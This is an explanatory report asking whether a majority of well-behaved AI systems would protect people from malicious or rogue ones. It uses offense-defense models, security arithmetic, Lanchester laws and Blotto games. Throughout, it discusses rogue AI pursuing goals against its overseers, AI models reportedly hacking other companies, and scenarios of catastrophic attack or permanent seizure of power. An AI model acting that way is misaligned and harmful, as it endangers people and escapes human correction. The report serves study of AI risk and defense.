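# Why outnumbering malicious AI systems may not keep us safe

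## The claim that good AI systems will outnumber bad ones

An AI system can do serious harm because its owner wants it to, as when a criminal uses a capable model to break into a bank's computers, or because it pursues harmful goals against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Researchers call the second kind a rogue AI. As AI systems have become better at writing software, planning and acting without supervision, the people who build and study them have argued about how much harm either kind could do and what would stop it.

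Many people expect other AI systems to protect us from malicious ones. They reason that most people are not malicious, so most AI systems will serve decent ends, and together these will detect and stop the few that do not. In this report, the attacker is the party trying to cause a harm and the defender is the party trying to prevent it. Either may be a person, an organization or an AI system. People who hold this view expect defenders to have more systems, more total computing power or more working hours than attackers, and they expect that advantage to be enough to stop the attackers.

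The strongest form of the argument starts from the premise that few people want a catastrophe. AI systems mostly do what their owners want, so the purposes they are used for roughly match the mix of intentions among people. Capable models spread fast, so a malicious owner has no capability that banks, hospitals and police forces lack. When systems of similar ability come into conflict, the side with more of them usually wins. The argument allows that some attacks can still succeed, just as burglars operate in well-policed cities without taking them over, so long as no attack grows beyond what everyone else can contain.

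### Who has argued it

Sam Altman made an early version of this claim in 2015, when he and Elon Musk were launching OpenAI and planned to give its research away. An interviewer asked whether that could also empower a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that the good majority of humans already keeps the bad minority in check, and that many AIs would probably do the same to the occasional bad actor. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that this overlooked the difficulty of controlling a superintelligent AI. He thought that anyone who could use one at all, even Dr. Evil, would have more control over it than we had any right to expect.

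The computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made this claim on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He expected superintelligence to arrive gradually, with many groups improving systems that start out about as smart as a cat and learning to build guardrails as they go. If one system goes rogue, he said, people can send the good ones after it, "my smart AI police against your rogue AI." If a foreign leader used an AI to persuade Americans to vote a certain way, for example, LeCun said it would never reach the voters, because their own AI assistants would be at least as smart and would screen it out as a spam filter does junk mail. This argument depends on nobody getting far ahead, which LeCun thought unlikely because knowledge leaks out. He said other groups reproduced AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, within three months, without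 much detail to work from.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, emphasizes computing power more than the number of systems. In a 2024 essay covered by TIME, he argued that as long as everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and institutions with more computing power can check bad actors with less. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a policy specialist, responded in the TIME article that not all large actors are benevolent. Zuckerberg went further in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* in August 2026, writing that defenders will get more intelligence out of the same models because they can run them on more hardware, and that they will sometimes have better models too.

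One of Zuckerberg's main examples is computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to achieve an effect. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability, and it protects only the machines it is installed on. The attack surface is all the points at which an attack could be made, which for a company means every server, laptop and supplier, and every employee who opens attachments. Zuckerberg reasons that if only one person had a superintelligence for hacking, that person could break into almost anything. If everyone had one, he argues, people would use it to find and patch flaws across the whole attack surface, and every system would end up more secure than it is today.

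He also argues that good owners will have good machines. People will not trust an AI agent with their private affairs if it works against them, so if billions of people use such agents, developers must already have worked out how to make agents serve their users. This conclusion seems premature, because wide use would show only that people trust their agents in the situations they have met so far, not how the agents would behave in a new one.

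Advocates of open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run, make a narrower case. By early August 2026, more than 270 companies and organizations had signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect, simulate and answer attacks, and that many teams can find and fix vulnerabilities that a few would miss. They concede that nobody can recall weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. If they are right, defenders would do badly without these models, but it doesn't follow that having them is enough to win. Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, discusses this "good guy with an AI" position in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, but has other reasons for hope. The best closed models have stayed about six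 months ahead of the best open ones, which could give everyone else some warning, and he expects governments to react hard to the first serious attack.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is often grouped with people who make this claim, but his proposal has a different basis. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, wants people to speed up protective technologies, such as air filtering, open-source vaccines and secure software, without assuming that good people or good AIs are in charge. He criticizes people who want only to spread AI widely. He argues that where attack is easy, wide access leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody seizing permanent power as everyone's protector. He wants to change the offense-defense balance, meaning how easy it is to carry out an attack relative to defending against it, for a given kind of attack and given actors.

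An essay on the blog The Course Correct defines the offense-defense balance as the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's cost in a particular conflict. If seizing half of a mountainous country costs three times as much as protecting it, the balance is 3:1 and favors defense. If the invader wants all the territory, the balance between the same two countries may be 1:1, because the defender's population is too small to cover it. A technology therefore has no single balance, and the claim that "AI favors defense" can't be checked until it specifies the conflict and what the attacker wants.

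If the ratio is 1:2, a defender needs twice the attacker's budget to hold off the attack, and if it is 1:50, fifty times as much. A large enough majority can therefore overcome a bad ratio by outspending the attacker, provided that more spending produces more protection, and produces it where the attack comes.

### Three meanings of "more defenders"

LeCun's police, Zuckerberg's computing power and the open letter's many teams are different kinds of majority, and people who make the argument tend to switch between them.

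The claim that good AI systems will outnumber bad ones may refer to copies of one model, since a developer who has trained a model can run it many times over. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio points out that a single trained system could provide hundreds of thousands of instances that work without a break. His example is AI systems doing AI research, but the same arithmetic applies to systems used for defense. These copies can watch a great many machines at once, but they bring no new ideas because they have all had the same training.

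The claim may also mean that good AI systems will have more total resources, such as computing power, money and hours of skilled work. The number of systems then hardly matters, since one system running on a huge data center may outdo thousands running on laptops. Zuckerberg uses the claim in this sense, but he concedes that an AI improving its own efficiency might outmatch everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's hardware.

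Or it may mean more independent kinds of defender, with different designs, training data and developers, so that there is no special reason to expect a trick that works on one to work on another. Zuckerberg also appeals to this idea when he asks for several leading labs whose models hold different values and check each other. The open letter draws on it too when it warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

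Adding copies of a model, giving each copy more computing time, and adding different models solve different problems. Suppose a million firms use copies of one model to screen their incoming messages, and an attacker finds a message that the model wrongly takes for harmless. The attacker now has a way into all million firms. Doubling each copy's computing time may or may not expose the trick. Adding a model from an unrelated developer would force the attacker to fool that model too. But if most of the firms have no system watching them at all, they need more copies, and a dozen diverse systems would be of little use.

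### Bengio's statement of the dispute

A year before that essay, Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), asked readers to put probabilities on four statements. P(A) is the chance that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford. Given that, P(B) is the chance that someone on Earth deliberately directs such a system at a catastrophic goal, and P(C) the chance that someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. P(D) is the chance that existing defenses protect us even so. The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

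P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

Anyone who believes that the good AIs will win is assuming, roughly, that P(D) is close to 1. If the other three probabilities are each set to 0.5 for illustration, the risk is 0.375 × (1 − P(D)). Raising P(D) from 0.9 to 0.99 then cuts the risk from 3.75% to under 0.4%, so the result depends heavily on P(D). Wide access to AI may raise P(D) by arming defenders, but it also raises P(B) and P(C), because those are the probabilities that at least one person with access will do the dangerous thing. Bengio estimates that cutting access a thousandfold would cut the total risk by almost as much.

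In Question 7 of the FAQ, an imagined skeptic objects that restricting access would weaken us against a rogue AI. The skeptic expects safe AIs to be diverse and hopes they will be the majority, since accidents and malicious actors are the exception. Bengio does not dispute that safe AIs may be the majority, and he agrees that a large and diverse set of safe systems "of comparable intelligence" should help to counter a rogue one. His main fear is a discovery that could make one system far more intelligent than the rest.

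In the 2024 essay he takes up the argument that if everyone had a human-level AI, the good AIs would beat the bad ones because there are more good people. His reasons for doubting it are these:

- An owner's goodwill does not guarantee that the owner's AI will behave well.
- Defenders may not discover countermeasures in time.
- A lethal first strike could settle the matter before the majority responds.
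- A rogue AI can choose its method of attack, and can choose one that strongly favors the attacker.
- Biological weapons are a prime candidate, since an attacker can develop them in silence and release them at once while the defender struggles to find a cure.

Bengio writes only that the rogue minority's defeat is not at all sure, and he still wants people to look for countermeasures. His reasons are all compatible with good systems being more numerous, though the point about goodwill makes it harder to say which systems count as good. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, made a similar argument against Zuckerberg's essay. Fortune (2026) reported that AI models had hacked other companies at least three times, and that these models included Meta's own, which Meta would presumably have counted among the defenders. Aguirre asked why Meta thought that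 anyone could control something far more capable, according to the same report.

### The argument from history

If new technology regularly helped attackers more than defenders, we should see evidence of it in history. Maxwell Tabarrok looked for this evidence in his essay *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* and found very little. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-millionfold since the 1970s, yet viruses and ransomware have not come to endanger a large share of the internet economy. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold, with no noticeable effect on biological attacks. Deaths in war as a share of world population fluctuated between 1400 and 2013 with almost no long-run trend, even though warfare went from swords to airstrikes.

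Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers are also defenders. Hackers need good security themselves, and an invader has to hold the ground it takes, so a technology that makes attack easier also exposes its users to attack. He still expects AI to change the world a great deal, but he concludes that people who predict a huge upset in the offense-defense balance carry the burden of proof.

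A published reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the offense-defense balance. The balance is defined for a particular pair of opponents, typically two states contesting a piece of territory. Strong defenses can raise the death toll by prolonging a war, as in the First World War. Control of territory might be a better measure, and it suggests that the balance has changed. Four states now hold about 30% of the world's land, whereas the four strongest groups 100,000 years ago held far less than 1%.

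For anyone worried about a rogue AI, the reply's more important point is that a temporary advantage can be enough. A conquered people gains nothing when the balance evens out later. Tabarrok's explanation also may not apply to a rogue AI, because a machine that poisoned the air would not have to defend itself against poisoned air. Even between human rivals, being both attacker and defender does not guarantee peace. In an example from The Course Correct, one country faces a ratio of 3:1 when it attacks its neighbor, while the neighbor faces 1:6 when it attacks back. The product of the two ratios is 1:2, and both countries have reason to prefer attack.

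Another part of the reply is weaker. Its author observes that wars killing more than 100 people per 100,000 of world population were unknown before 1600 and have happened several times a century since, so wars seem to have become more destructive. A commenter pointed out that the English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5% of the population but barely moved the global figure, because the rest of the world was not in it. Modern wars may stand out mainly because more of the world fights at once. The reply's author called this a good point.

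The reply seems right about measurement, but it addresses only the graph of war deaths, not the record on hacking and biology that Tabarrok cites. That record is evidence that giving many people cheap tools does not automatically bring disaster, but it is much weaker evidence that the number of defenders prevented one. Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten that the median death toll in the non-state bioterrorism incidents on Wikipedia's list is zero, which he attributes to most bioterrorists being very bad at their job. Capable AI could remove the protection that this incompetence provides, however many decent people there are.

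Even if decent people and the AI systems working for them are the large majority in copies, in computing power, and perhaps even in kinds of system, their numbers will protect us only if other conditions also hold.

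## One success among many attempts

Early on 12 October 1984, a bomb went off in the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, and much of her cabinet were staying for their party's conference. It killed five people, but Thatcher was unhurt. The Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document* reports that the Provisional IRA, which had planted the bomb, told her in a statement that "we only have to be lucky once", while she would have to be lucky always.

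Condoleezza Rice, then the US national security advisor, later made the same point about terrorists, after the 9/11 Commission published its findings (Bullock, 2004, *United States Safer But Not Yet Safe, Says Rice*). Computer security people also repeat it often. In APNIC's *Defenders have to be right 100% of the time* (2019), a contributor complains, "I am so tired of hearing this," but concedes that attackers have a significant edge.

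If the saying is right, it is bad news for anyone counting on a good majority, because defenders could win nearly every encounter and still lose. Whether it is right depends on a little arithmetic. Suppose each attempt succeeds with chance p, and the attacker makes n independent attempts. All of them fail with chance (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success (p = 0.001), the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5% after a hundred attempts, 63% after a thousand, and over 99% after five thousand. As a rule of thumb, an attacker who can make about 1/p attempts will probably succeed at least once.

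The formula assumes that attempts are independent, that p stays the same, and that failing costs the attacker nothing. The IRA was in no such position. It spent two years on the Brighton attack and scouted the party conferences of 1982 and 1983 first, and a group that works at that pace will never make a thousand attempts. The saying fits cheap attempts much better, and AI agents make attempts cheap. Bianco, in *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics*, writes that an attacker whose AI fails 95% of the time still succeeds, because another try costs almost nothing. At a 5% success rate, sixty independent tries give a 95% chance of getting in at least once. (David Bianco works at Splunk, which sells security software.)

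The formula does not include the number of defenders. Doubling the guards at a bank, for example, does not make a hospital across town any safer. Defenders can change the result only by lowering p, reducing the number of attempts, or giving attackers more to lose if they fail.

### Independent checks

Defenders lower p when several of them examine the same attempt. Suppose an attack has to pass k checks, and each check independently misses a fraction m of attacks. The attack succeeds only if every check misses it, so p = m^k. Three checks that each miss one attack in ten give p = 0.001, the figure used above. Two more such checks lower p to 0.00001, and the chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds falls from 63% to about 1%.

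The strongest argument for relying on a good majority is that each extra check forces the attacker to make ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. To hold the risk at 1%, the defender needs five such checks against a thousand attempts and only eight against a million. So if AI systems are cheap to run, defenders can add enough checks to withstand a great many attempts, provided that the checks miss different attacks, but copies of one model may miss the same ones.

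The checks also have to be on the route that the attacker takes. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026), a paper from an industry group, combines the two calculations by multiplying miss rates along each route into a system and then asking how likely it is that at least one route works:

P(breach) = 1 − ∏ over routes (1 − ∏ over layers b)

Here b is the chance of getting past one layer, and ∏ means "multiply together". With three layers and b = 0.1, the chance of a breach through any single route is 0.1%, but a system with a hundred such routes has a 9.5% chance of a breach. The paper's numbers are illustrations, since nobody can measure these quantities precisely.

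Its worked example compares two ways of stealing a company's data. A direct attack on the database has to get past a patched flaw, a segmented network and encryption, so its chance of success is one in a billion. The attacker can instead send a deceptive email to a developer, infect the developer's personal computer and use the passwords stored in its browser. This works about once in 2,200 tries, mainly because the last step succeeds 90% of the time. Adding a check that stops nine attacks in ten would cut the total risk tenfold if it protected the developer's route, but would barely reduce it if it protected the database.

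Defenders can also remove routes by retiring old systems or cutting connections that nobody needs. In the hundred-route example, closing ninety routes lowers the risk from 9.5% to about 1%. Adding a fourth layer to every route has the same effect but requires a hundred new checks. Removing routes is therefore sometimes a better option than adding defenders.

### The attacker's dilemma

Getting in is rarely the whole job. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, drew on their work defending the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin to divide an intrusion into seven stages, which they called a kill chain. The intruder

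1. researches the target,
2. packages an exploit with a program that gives remote access,
3. delivers the package, often as an email attachment,
4. triggers the exploit,
5. installs the remote-access program,
6. opens a channel to control it, and
7. only then steals or damages anything.

In an attack with several stages, the attacker has to get through every one, because blocking any stage stops the attempt. If an attack takes ten steps and each has a 70% chance of escaping notice, the chance that all ten escape notice is 0.7^10, or 2.8%. A defender who catches only 30% of steps therefore still stops about 97% of attacks.

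Security practitioners have made this argument for years. Bejtlich (2009) pointed out in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* that a defender needs to detect only one sign of an intruder to start responding, and that a larger intrusion leaves more signs. Bianco (2022) calls this the attacker's dilemma in *Five Lies and a Truth* and considers it more accurate than the traditional saying.

The argument is sound if defenders can see what is happening and act before the attack is over, but they can't always do so. Bejtlich admits that visibility is often outside the security team's control because other departments own the computers. Bianco warns that AI agents can run through the whole chain in minutes, while human intruders took days or weeks. At that speed, an alarm that someone reads the next morning is useful mainly for investigating the attack.

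The attacker's dilemma does not cancel the effect of repetition either. An intruder with a 2.8% chance of success per attempt has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty-five attempts, if nothing changes between attempts.

Hutchins and colleagues reply that defenders learn something about the next attempt from each failed one, because attackers reuse tools that are expensive to replace. They describe three attempts by the same group over seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery, examine the package and discover a zero-day, which is a vulnerability that an attacker knows and the defender does not. In March the attackers reuse that exploit with new packaging and a new delivery method that get around the December defenses, but by then at least one other measure is in place. By June the defenders have detection and blocking at every stage from packaging to remote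 control.

If the defender learned enough from each failed attempt to halve the attacker's chances on the next, an attacker with a 2.8% chance on the first attempt would have less than a 6% chance of ever succeeding, however many attempts followed. Hutchins and colleagues conclude that such attackers have no inherent advantage. That seems too strong as a general claim, since they say it requires defenders to adapt faster than attackers. But they do show that persistence can work against the attacker, which the simple formula leaves out.

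### Capture and deterrence

Failure can also lead to attackers' arrest, and one arrest can prevent a whole series of attempts. Patrick Magee, who planted the Brighton bomb, had abandoned a plan to bomb a pub in Lancashire the year before, when he noticed that he was under surveillance, and escaped to Dublin. After Brighton, police matched a palm print on the hotel's registration card to him, and in June 1985 they arrested him in Glasgow along with four others. The group had been preparing sixteen bombs, mostly for seaside resorts.

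Suppose that each failed attempt ends the attacker's career with chance c. An attempt then has three possible outcomes: success, with chance p; failure and capture, with chance (1 − p)c; or failure and escape, after which the attacker is back at the start. Ignoring the escapes, which settle nothing, the chance that the career ends in success is

p / (p + (1 − p)c)

For p = 0.001 and c = 0.1, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is about 1%, even if it is willing to keep trying forever. Without the risk of capture, the same attacker would be certain to succeed eventually. Even a modest one-in-ten chance of arrest after each failure protects as much here as two extra checks did against a thousand attempts.

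The risk of capture also deters people. Someone who weighs gains and losses will make an attempt only if p times the gain from success exceeds (1 − p)c times the loss from being caught. With the numbers above, the gain has to be about a hundred times the loss. Most would-be criminals who face such odds don't go ahead, which may explain part of the good record that optimists attribute to the number of decent people.

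This protection depends on how many attackers there are. If a hundred people act separately and each has a 1% chance of ever succeeding, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will. The Cloud Security Alliance paper predicts that AI will enlarge this group by letting people with little skill run competent attacks.

AI also weakens capture in a more basic way. An arrest removes both a person's skills and their intentions, whereas shutting down one copy of an AI system leaves every other copy as capable as before, and its operator can start a replacement at once. So c should be the chance that a failure leads defenders to the operator, or to all the copies and the machines they run on. The lifetime success rate in the example rises from 1% to 50% if that chance is one in a thousand, and to 91% if it is one in ten thousand. Deterrence weakens too, because a lost copy is easy to replace,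 though a human operator may still fear prison. A rogue AI might hold back for fear of exposing its whole plan, but one that expects its developers to replace it soon has less reason to wait.

A good counterargument is that copies have the same habits. Bianco notes that once defenders have identified an attacker's method, they can share its description and block it everywhere. He also expects AI attackers to be more predictable than human ones and easier to fool with honeypots, which are decoy systems set up only to be attacked. Honeypots are valuable because touching one reveals the attacker. They hardly slow the search, since in a network where a fifth of the apparent targets are decoys, an attacker choosing at random needs only 1.25 tries on average to hit a real one.

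Defenders can sometimes identify and block an attack method even when they can't catch the attacker. If the attackers are copies of a single AI system that keeps using the same few methods, this could work better than arresting people one at a time. How well it works depends on how quickly the attacker can devise a new method and how many defenders get the warning in time.

### The cost of false alarms

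A check sensitive enough to catch attacks will also flag some harmless actions. These false alarms, left out of the analysis so far, limit how many checks a defender can use.

If one action in a million is malicious, a detector that catches 99% of malicious actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will produce about 10,000 false alarms per million actions and, very probably, one real alarm. Any given alarm then has roughly a one in 10,000 chance of being genuine.

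People tend to judge such a detector by its 99% and forget how rare attacks are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson applied this to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small installation that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that catches every intrusion can flag only about one in 100,000 harmless events. If it flags one in 1,000, it raises a hundred false alarms a day and only 2% of its alarms are real. He expected that nobody would care about the alarms by then. Several of the detectors whose published test results he reviewed had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than he thought necessary.

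Axelsson based his view of the human operator on studies of places such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run the experiment in computer security. Those studies suggested that most operators would distrust a system long before half its alarms were false. He also cited old advice to burglars to tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to it going off for no reason. The APNIC contributor lists a real alert lost among thousands of false ones as one of the ordinary ways prevention fails.

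Adding detectors makes this worse if any one of them can raise the alarm. It helps a great deal if they all have to agree, though some attacks then get through. The table assumes the detectors err independently and again counts a million actions, one of them malicious.

| Detectors | False alarms if any one can raise the alarm | Chance of catching the attack | False alarms if all must agree | Chance of catching the attack |
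|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 99% | 10,000 | 99% |
| 2 | 19,900 | 99.99% | 100 | 98% |
| 3 | 29,701 | over 99.99% | 1 | 97% |
| 10 | 95,618 | over 99.99% | almost none | 90% |

Requiring agreement conflicts with the layered defense described earlier. Layers multiply the defender's protection only because each one can stop an attack by itself. But if each of five layers wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, the five together block nearly 5%. A bank that refused one legitimate payment in twenty would soon loosen its checks, and each check would then miss more attacks.

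As a compromise, defenders can let any detector raise a suspicion, then investigate before they act. An advantage in working hours would help with the investigations. Axelsson assumed a single security officer who also had other duties. At ten minutes each, 10,000 alarms would take that officer about 1,700 hours, whereas a defender with thousands of AI systems could examine them all the same day. The investigator is a second detector that must agree with the first, so it has to look at evidence that the first did not use. For example, an administrator who logs in from abroad at three in the morning will look suspicious to any number of systems that see only the login.

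Investigation also takes time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is expensive, and ignoring the signals, which makes the detector pointless. Waiting works well against a slow intruder, but if the intruder finishes in minutes, the defender may have to act sooner and accept more false alarms.

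Good AI systems help to search for attacks, but they also produce most of the harmless activity that has to be searched, because they too log in, move files, send messages and run code. If they multiply harmless activity tenfold while the number of attacks stays the same, a detector with the same error rate will produce ten times as many false alarms for each real attack.

### Losses that cannot be undone

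How much this matters depends on how much harm one successful attack does. The optimistic argument allows for some successful attacks, which is reasonable for many kinds of harm. A bank that loses money to fraud can cover the loss from profits, fix the weakness and continue operating. It is concerned with its average loss per year, so a defense that stops 99% of attempts does most of what the bank needs.

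The British state could recover from the Brighton bombing, though the people who died and their families could not. The party conference reopened at half past nine the same morning. The IRA needed to be lucky only once to kill Thatcher, but her party would then have chosen another leader, and defeating the government would have taken much more than one successful attack.

Some losses would leave nobody able to recover, such as human extinction or a permanent seizure of power by a rogue AI. Years without such a catastrophe can't make up for a year with one, so the relevant measure is the chance of getting through the whole period without any, rather than an average. The formula for repeated attempts gives this chance, with years in place of attempts. A yearly risk of 1% means a 26% risk over thirty years, about 40% over fifty and 63% over a century. To keep the fifty-year risk down to 1%,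 the yearly risk would have to be about one in 5,000.

Defenders also learn best from successful attacks, but only if they can recover from them. After a recoverable attack, they can study what went wrong and lower p for the next attempt, as the Lockheed Martin team did. To prevent an irrecoverable one, they have to learn from failed attempts and smaller disasters, which may not resemble it.

The yearly risk could fall over time, though. If it began at 1% and halved every ten years, the total risk over all future time would be about 18%, and roughly half of that would come in the first decade. Defenders who expect to have overwhelming numbers eventually would still have to survive the years before they do.

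## A spread-out defense against a concentrated or more capable attacker

How much a larger army gains from its numbers in an open battle depends on how many of its soldiers can attack at once. In *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), the British engineer Lanchester compared armies that fight with swords to armies that fight with guns. A swordsman can reach only the man in front of him, so roughly equal numbers fight at any moment, however large one army is. If 1,000 swordsmen meet 500 of equal skill, both sides lose men at about the same rate, and the larger army loses about 500 men in wiping out the smaller one. Riflemen can all fire at once, and several can shoot at the same target. By Lanchester's calculation, 1,000 riflemen lose only 134 men in wiping out 500 of equal skill.

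MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives the result for guns in a few lines. Take D defenders and A attackers. Each defender puts x attackers out of action per minute, and each attacker puts y defenders out of action. Then

dD/dt = −yA and dA/dt = −xD

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

xD² − yA² = constant

This quantity never changes sign during the battle, so the side that starts with the larger term wins. A side's strength is therefore the effectiveness of its members times the square of their number, which is Lanchester's square law. Under the linear law, which applies to swords, the constant quantity is xD − yA, so strength is effectiveness times number.

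Suppose 100 defenders face 10 attackers. To fight them to a draw, each attacker must be 10 times as effective as a defender under the linear law and 100 times as effective under the square law. If conflicts between AI systems followed the square law, a tenfold majority would be very hard to beat, and LeCun's picture of good AI police going after a rogue AI would be quite reassuring.

The square law assumes that all the defenders can join the fight. Lanchester concluded that a commander should avoid dividing an army. If 1,400 riflemen fight together against 1,000, they win and lose only about 400. If the smaller force instead fights them 700 at a time, it kills the first 700, loses about 300 of its own, and then meets the second 700 with roughly equal numbers.

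MacKay shows that a side forced to fight in N equal parts, one after another, has only 1/N of its former strength. If the hundred defenders stand in ten groups of ten, ten attackers who can fight one group at a time need to be only 10 times as effective as each defender, instead of 100 times. If every defender stands alone, attackers only slightly better than a single defender can beat all hundred.

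Most AI defenders work largely alone. Each guards only its owner's machines, and at any moment most well-behaved systems are doing other work, such as writing code or answering customers. An attacker who chooses the place and time will therefore face only the few systems defending that target.

Lanchester's laws are also only a rough guide even to war. MacKay reports that they fit the records of battles such as Kursk and the Ardennes poorly, and that when researchers fit the exponent to the data, it varies enormously from battle to battle. Horwood, MacKay and Price examined several air campaigns and found that air combat does not obey the square law. It depends instead on which side is attacking, an asymmetry the basic equations leave out.

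### Covering every point

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, use a model that drops the assumption of a single battle. An attacker wants to break through a front that has N points. The defenders can't tell where the attack will come, so they spread their D units evenly. The attacker masses its A units at as few points as possible, up to a limit of M at each, because crowded troops get in one another's way. Overcoming one unit of defenders costs B units of attackers. The expected force that gets through is

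E[S] = Σ max(0, aᵢ − B × d)

Here aᵢ is the attacking force at point i, which is M at each point until the attackers run out, and d is the defending force at each point, which is the smaller of D/N and M. The defenders at a point can stop B × d attackers. Any remaining attackers break through, and the formula adds them up across the front.

Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the model with ten points, a maximum concentration of 1 and a 2:1 ratio for a breakthrough. With those values, the formula gives the following results.

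| Units of defenders | Defenders at each point | Attackers they can stop there | Force that gets through, out of 1 unit | Force that gets through, out of 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Defenders who outnumber attackers four units to one still let a fifth of the attack through. Five units of defenders stop it completely. They would also stop an attack by ten units or a thousand, because no more than one unit of attackers can fit at any point. The defenders have reached saturation, meaning they cover every point of the attack surface as fully as is useful.

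The ratio of defenders to attackers doesn't decide the outcome here, because the defense holds if D is at least N × M / B, and that condition doesn't include the size of the attacking force. Defenders who know all the points they have to cover can therefore work out how large a force they need without knowing who will attack them. But doubling the number of points doubles the required force. A company that gives AI agents access to its email, payments and customer records is adding points to defend as well as defenders.

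Attackers can also make defenders spread out more than they need to. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies ran a long disinformation campaign about where they would land, and German forces had to guard many plausible beaches. The Allies then far outnumbered the defenders at the beaches they chose. But Garfinkel and Dafoe note that the Allies seem to have come close to the limit on how much force they could usefully concentrate, with congestion on Sword Beach in particular.

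Software may not have such a low limit. A thousand copies of an AI system can study the same login page without interfering with one another, although copies with the same training may soon stop finding anything new. If the maximum concentration in the example rose from 1 to 10, the defenders would need 50 units instead of 5.

AI defenders, however, can move much faster than an army, because an operator can start extra copies of a defensive system within minutes. This makes good warning extremely valuable. If the defenders in the example always saw the attack coming and arrived in time, they could stop one unit of attackers with half a unit, a tenth of what they need when they have to guard everything. But the extra copies still need permission to work on the machines under attack, and somebody has to notice the attack before it is over.

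In this model, equal growth on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. With one unit each, 0.8 units get through. That rises to 1.2 with two or three units each, then falls to 0.8 with four and zero with five. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern in several kinds of conflict, and they also find it in a model of the search for software flaws. The next few years can therefore get worse even if optimists are right about the long run.

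### When one breach is enough

The model resembles Colonel Blotto games, in which two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields without seeing each other's plans, and the larger force wins each field. Suppose a defender spreads 100 units evenly over ten fields and an attacker has only 11. The attacker can win one field for certain by placing all 11 units there. The defender still wins the game nine to one if the winner is whoever holds more fields, but loses if the attacker needs only one.

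The defender can do better by being unpredictable. If the defender keeps a field when forces are equal, placing 11 units on each of nine randomly chosen fields and the last unit on the tenth stops a massed attack nine times out of ten. But an attacker who expects this can put two units on each of five fields and take the weakly defended one half the time. To be certain of holding every field, the defender needs 110 units, 11 on each.

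Saturation is also impossible in some conflicts. When missiles attack a ship, the defenders have to meet each one separately. If A missiles face D interceptors, each interceptor hits its target with chance P, and each surviving missile hits the ship with chance Q, the expected number of hits is

E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that if both sides grow in proportion, the number of hits grows with them. For example, if each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping its missile and every surviving missile hits the ship, ten missiles against thirty interceptors produce 1.25 hits on average. A hundred missiles against three hundred interceptors produce 12.5. The defender has a three-to-one advantage in both cases, but the ship is much more likely to sink in the second. To hold the average at 1.25 against a hundred missiles, the defender would need more than six interceptors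 per missile.

Defenders could escape this problem by filling the air around the ship with so many interceptors that no missile could get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this would work, because the interceptors would interfere with one another. They think it is more plausible with swarms of defensive drones, which could hover, coordinate closely and each take on several attackers in turn, but they are far from certain.

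Attacks by AI systems can take either form. Closing off the ways into a company's network resembles guarding a border, because work done at one point stops every later attempt there. Checking a stream of deceptive messages resembles missile defense, because each message needs its own check, so ten times as many messages take ten times the work. Defenders with a majority of total computing power can run those checks, provided that their computing power grows at least as fast as the attacks do.

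### A more capable attacker

Defenders can hold a fully manned border because B is greater than 1, which gives them the edge in an even fight. A more capable attacker lowers B. If B falls to 0.5, a point with as many defenders as can fit stops only half of the attackers who fit there, and the rest break through. More defenders would not help because the point has no room for them.

Bengio most fears a sudden jump by one system, which would be an extreme case. In his scenario, someone discovers a better algorithm and runs it with the training data and computing power that developers already have. Nobody would be warned by the slow construction of new data centers, and other developers would have similar hardware but not the idea. He likens that person to someone holding dynamite, and wants a committee with strict procedures to decide even what to ask the system in its first tests. He thinks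 people and institutions would have a chance to adapt if AI improved slowly enough.

LeCun would reply that ideas leak, as they did with AlphaGo. That may well be right, but in his own example it took three months. That delay did little harm in Go, but a much better hacker might use it to do damage that later imitators could not repair.

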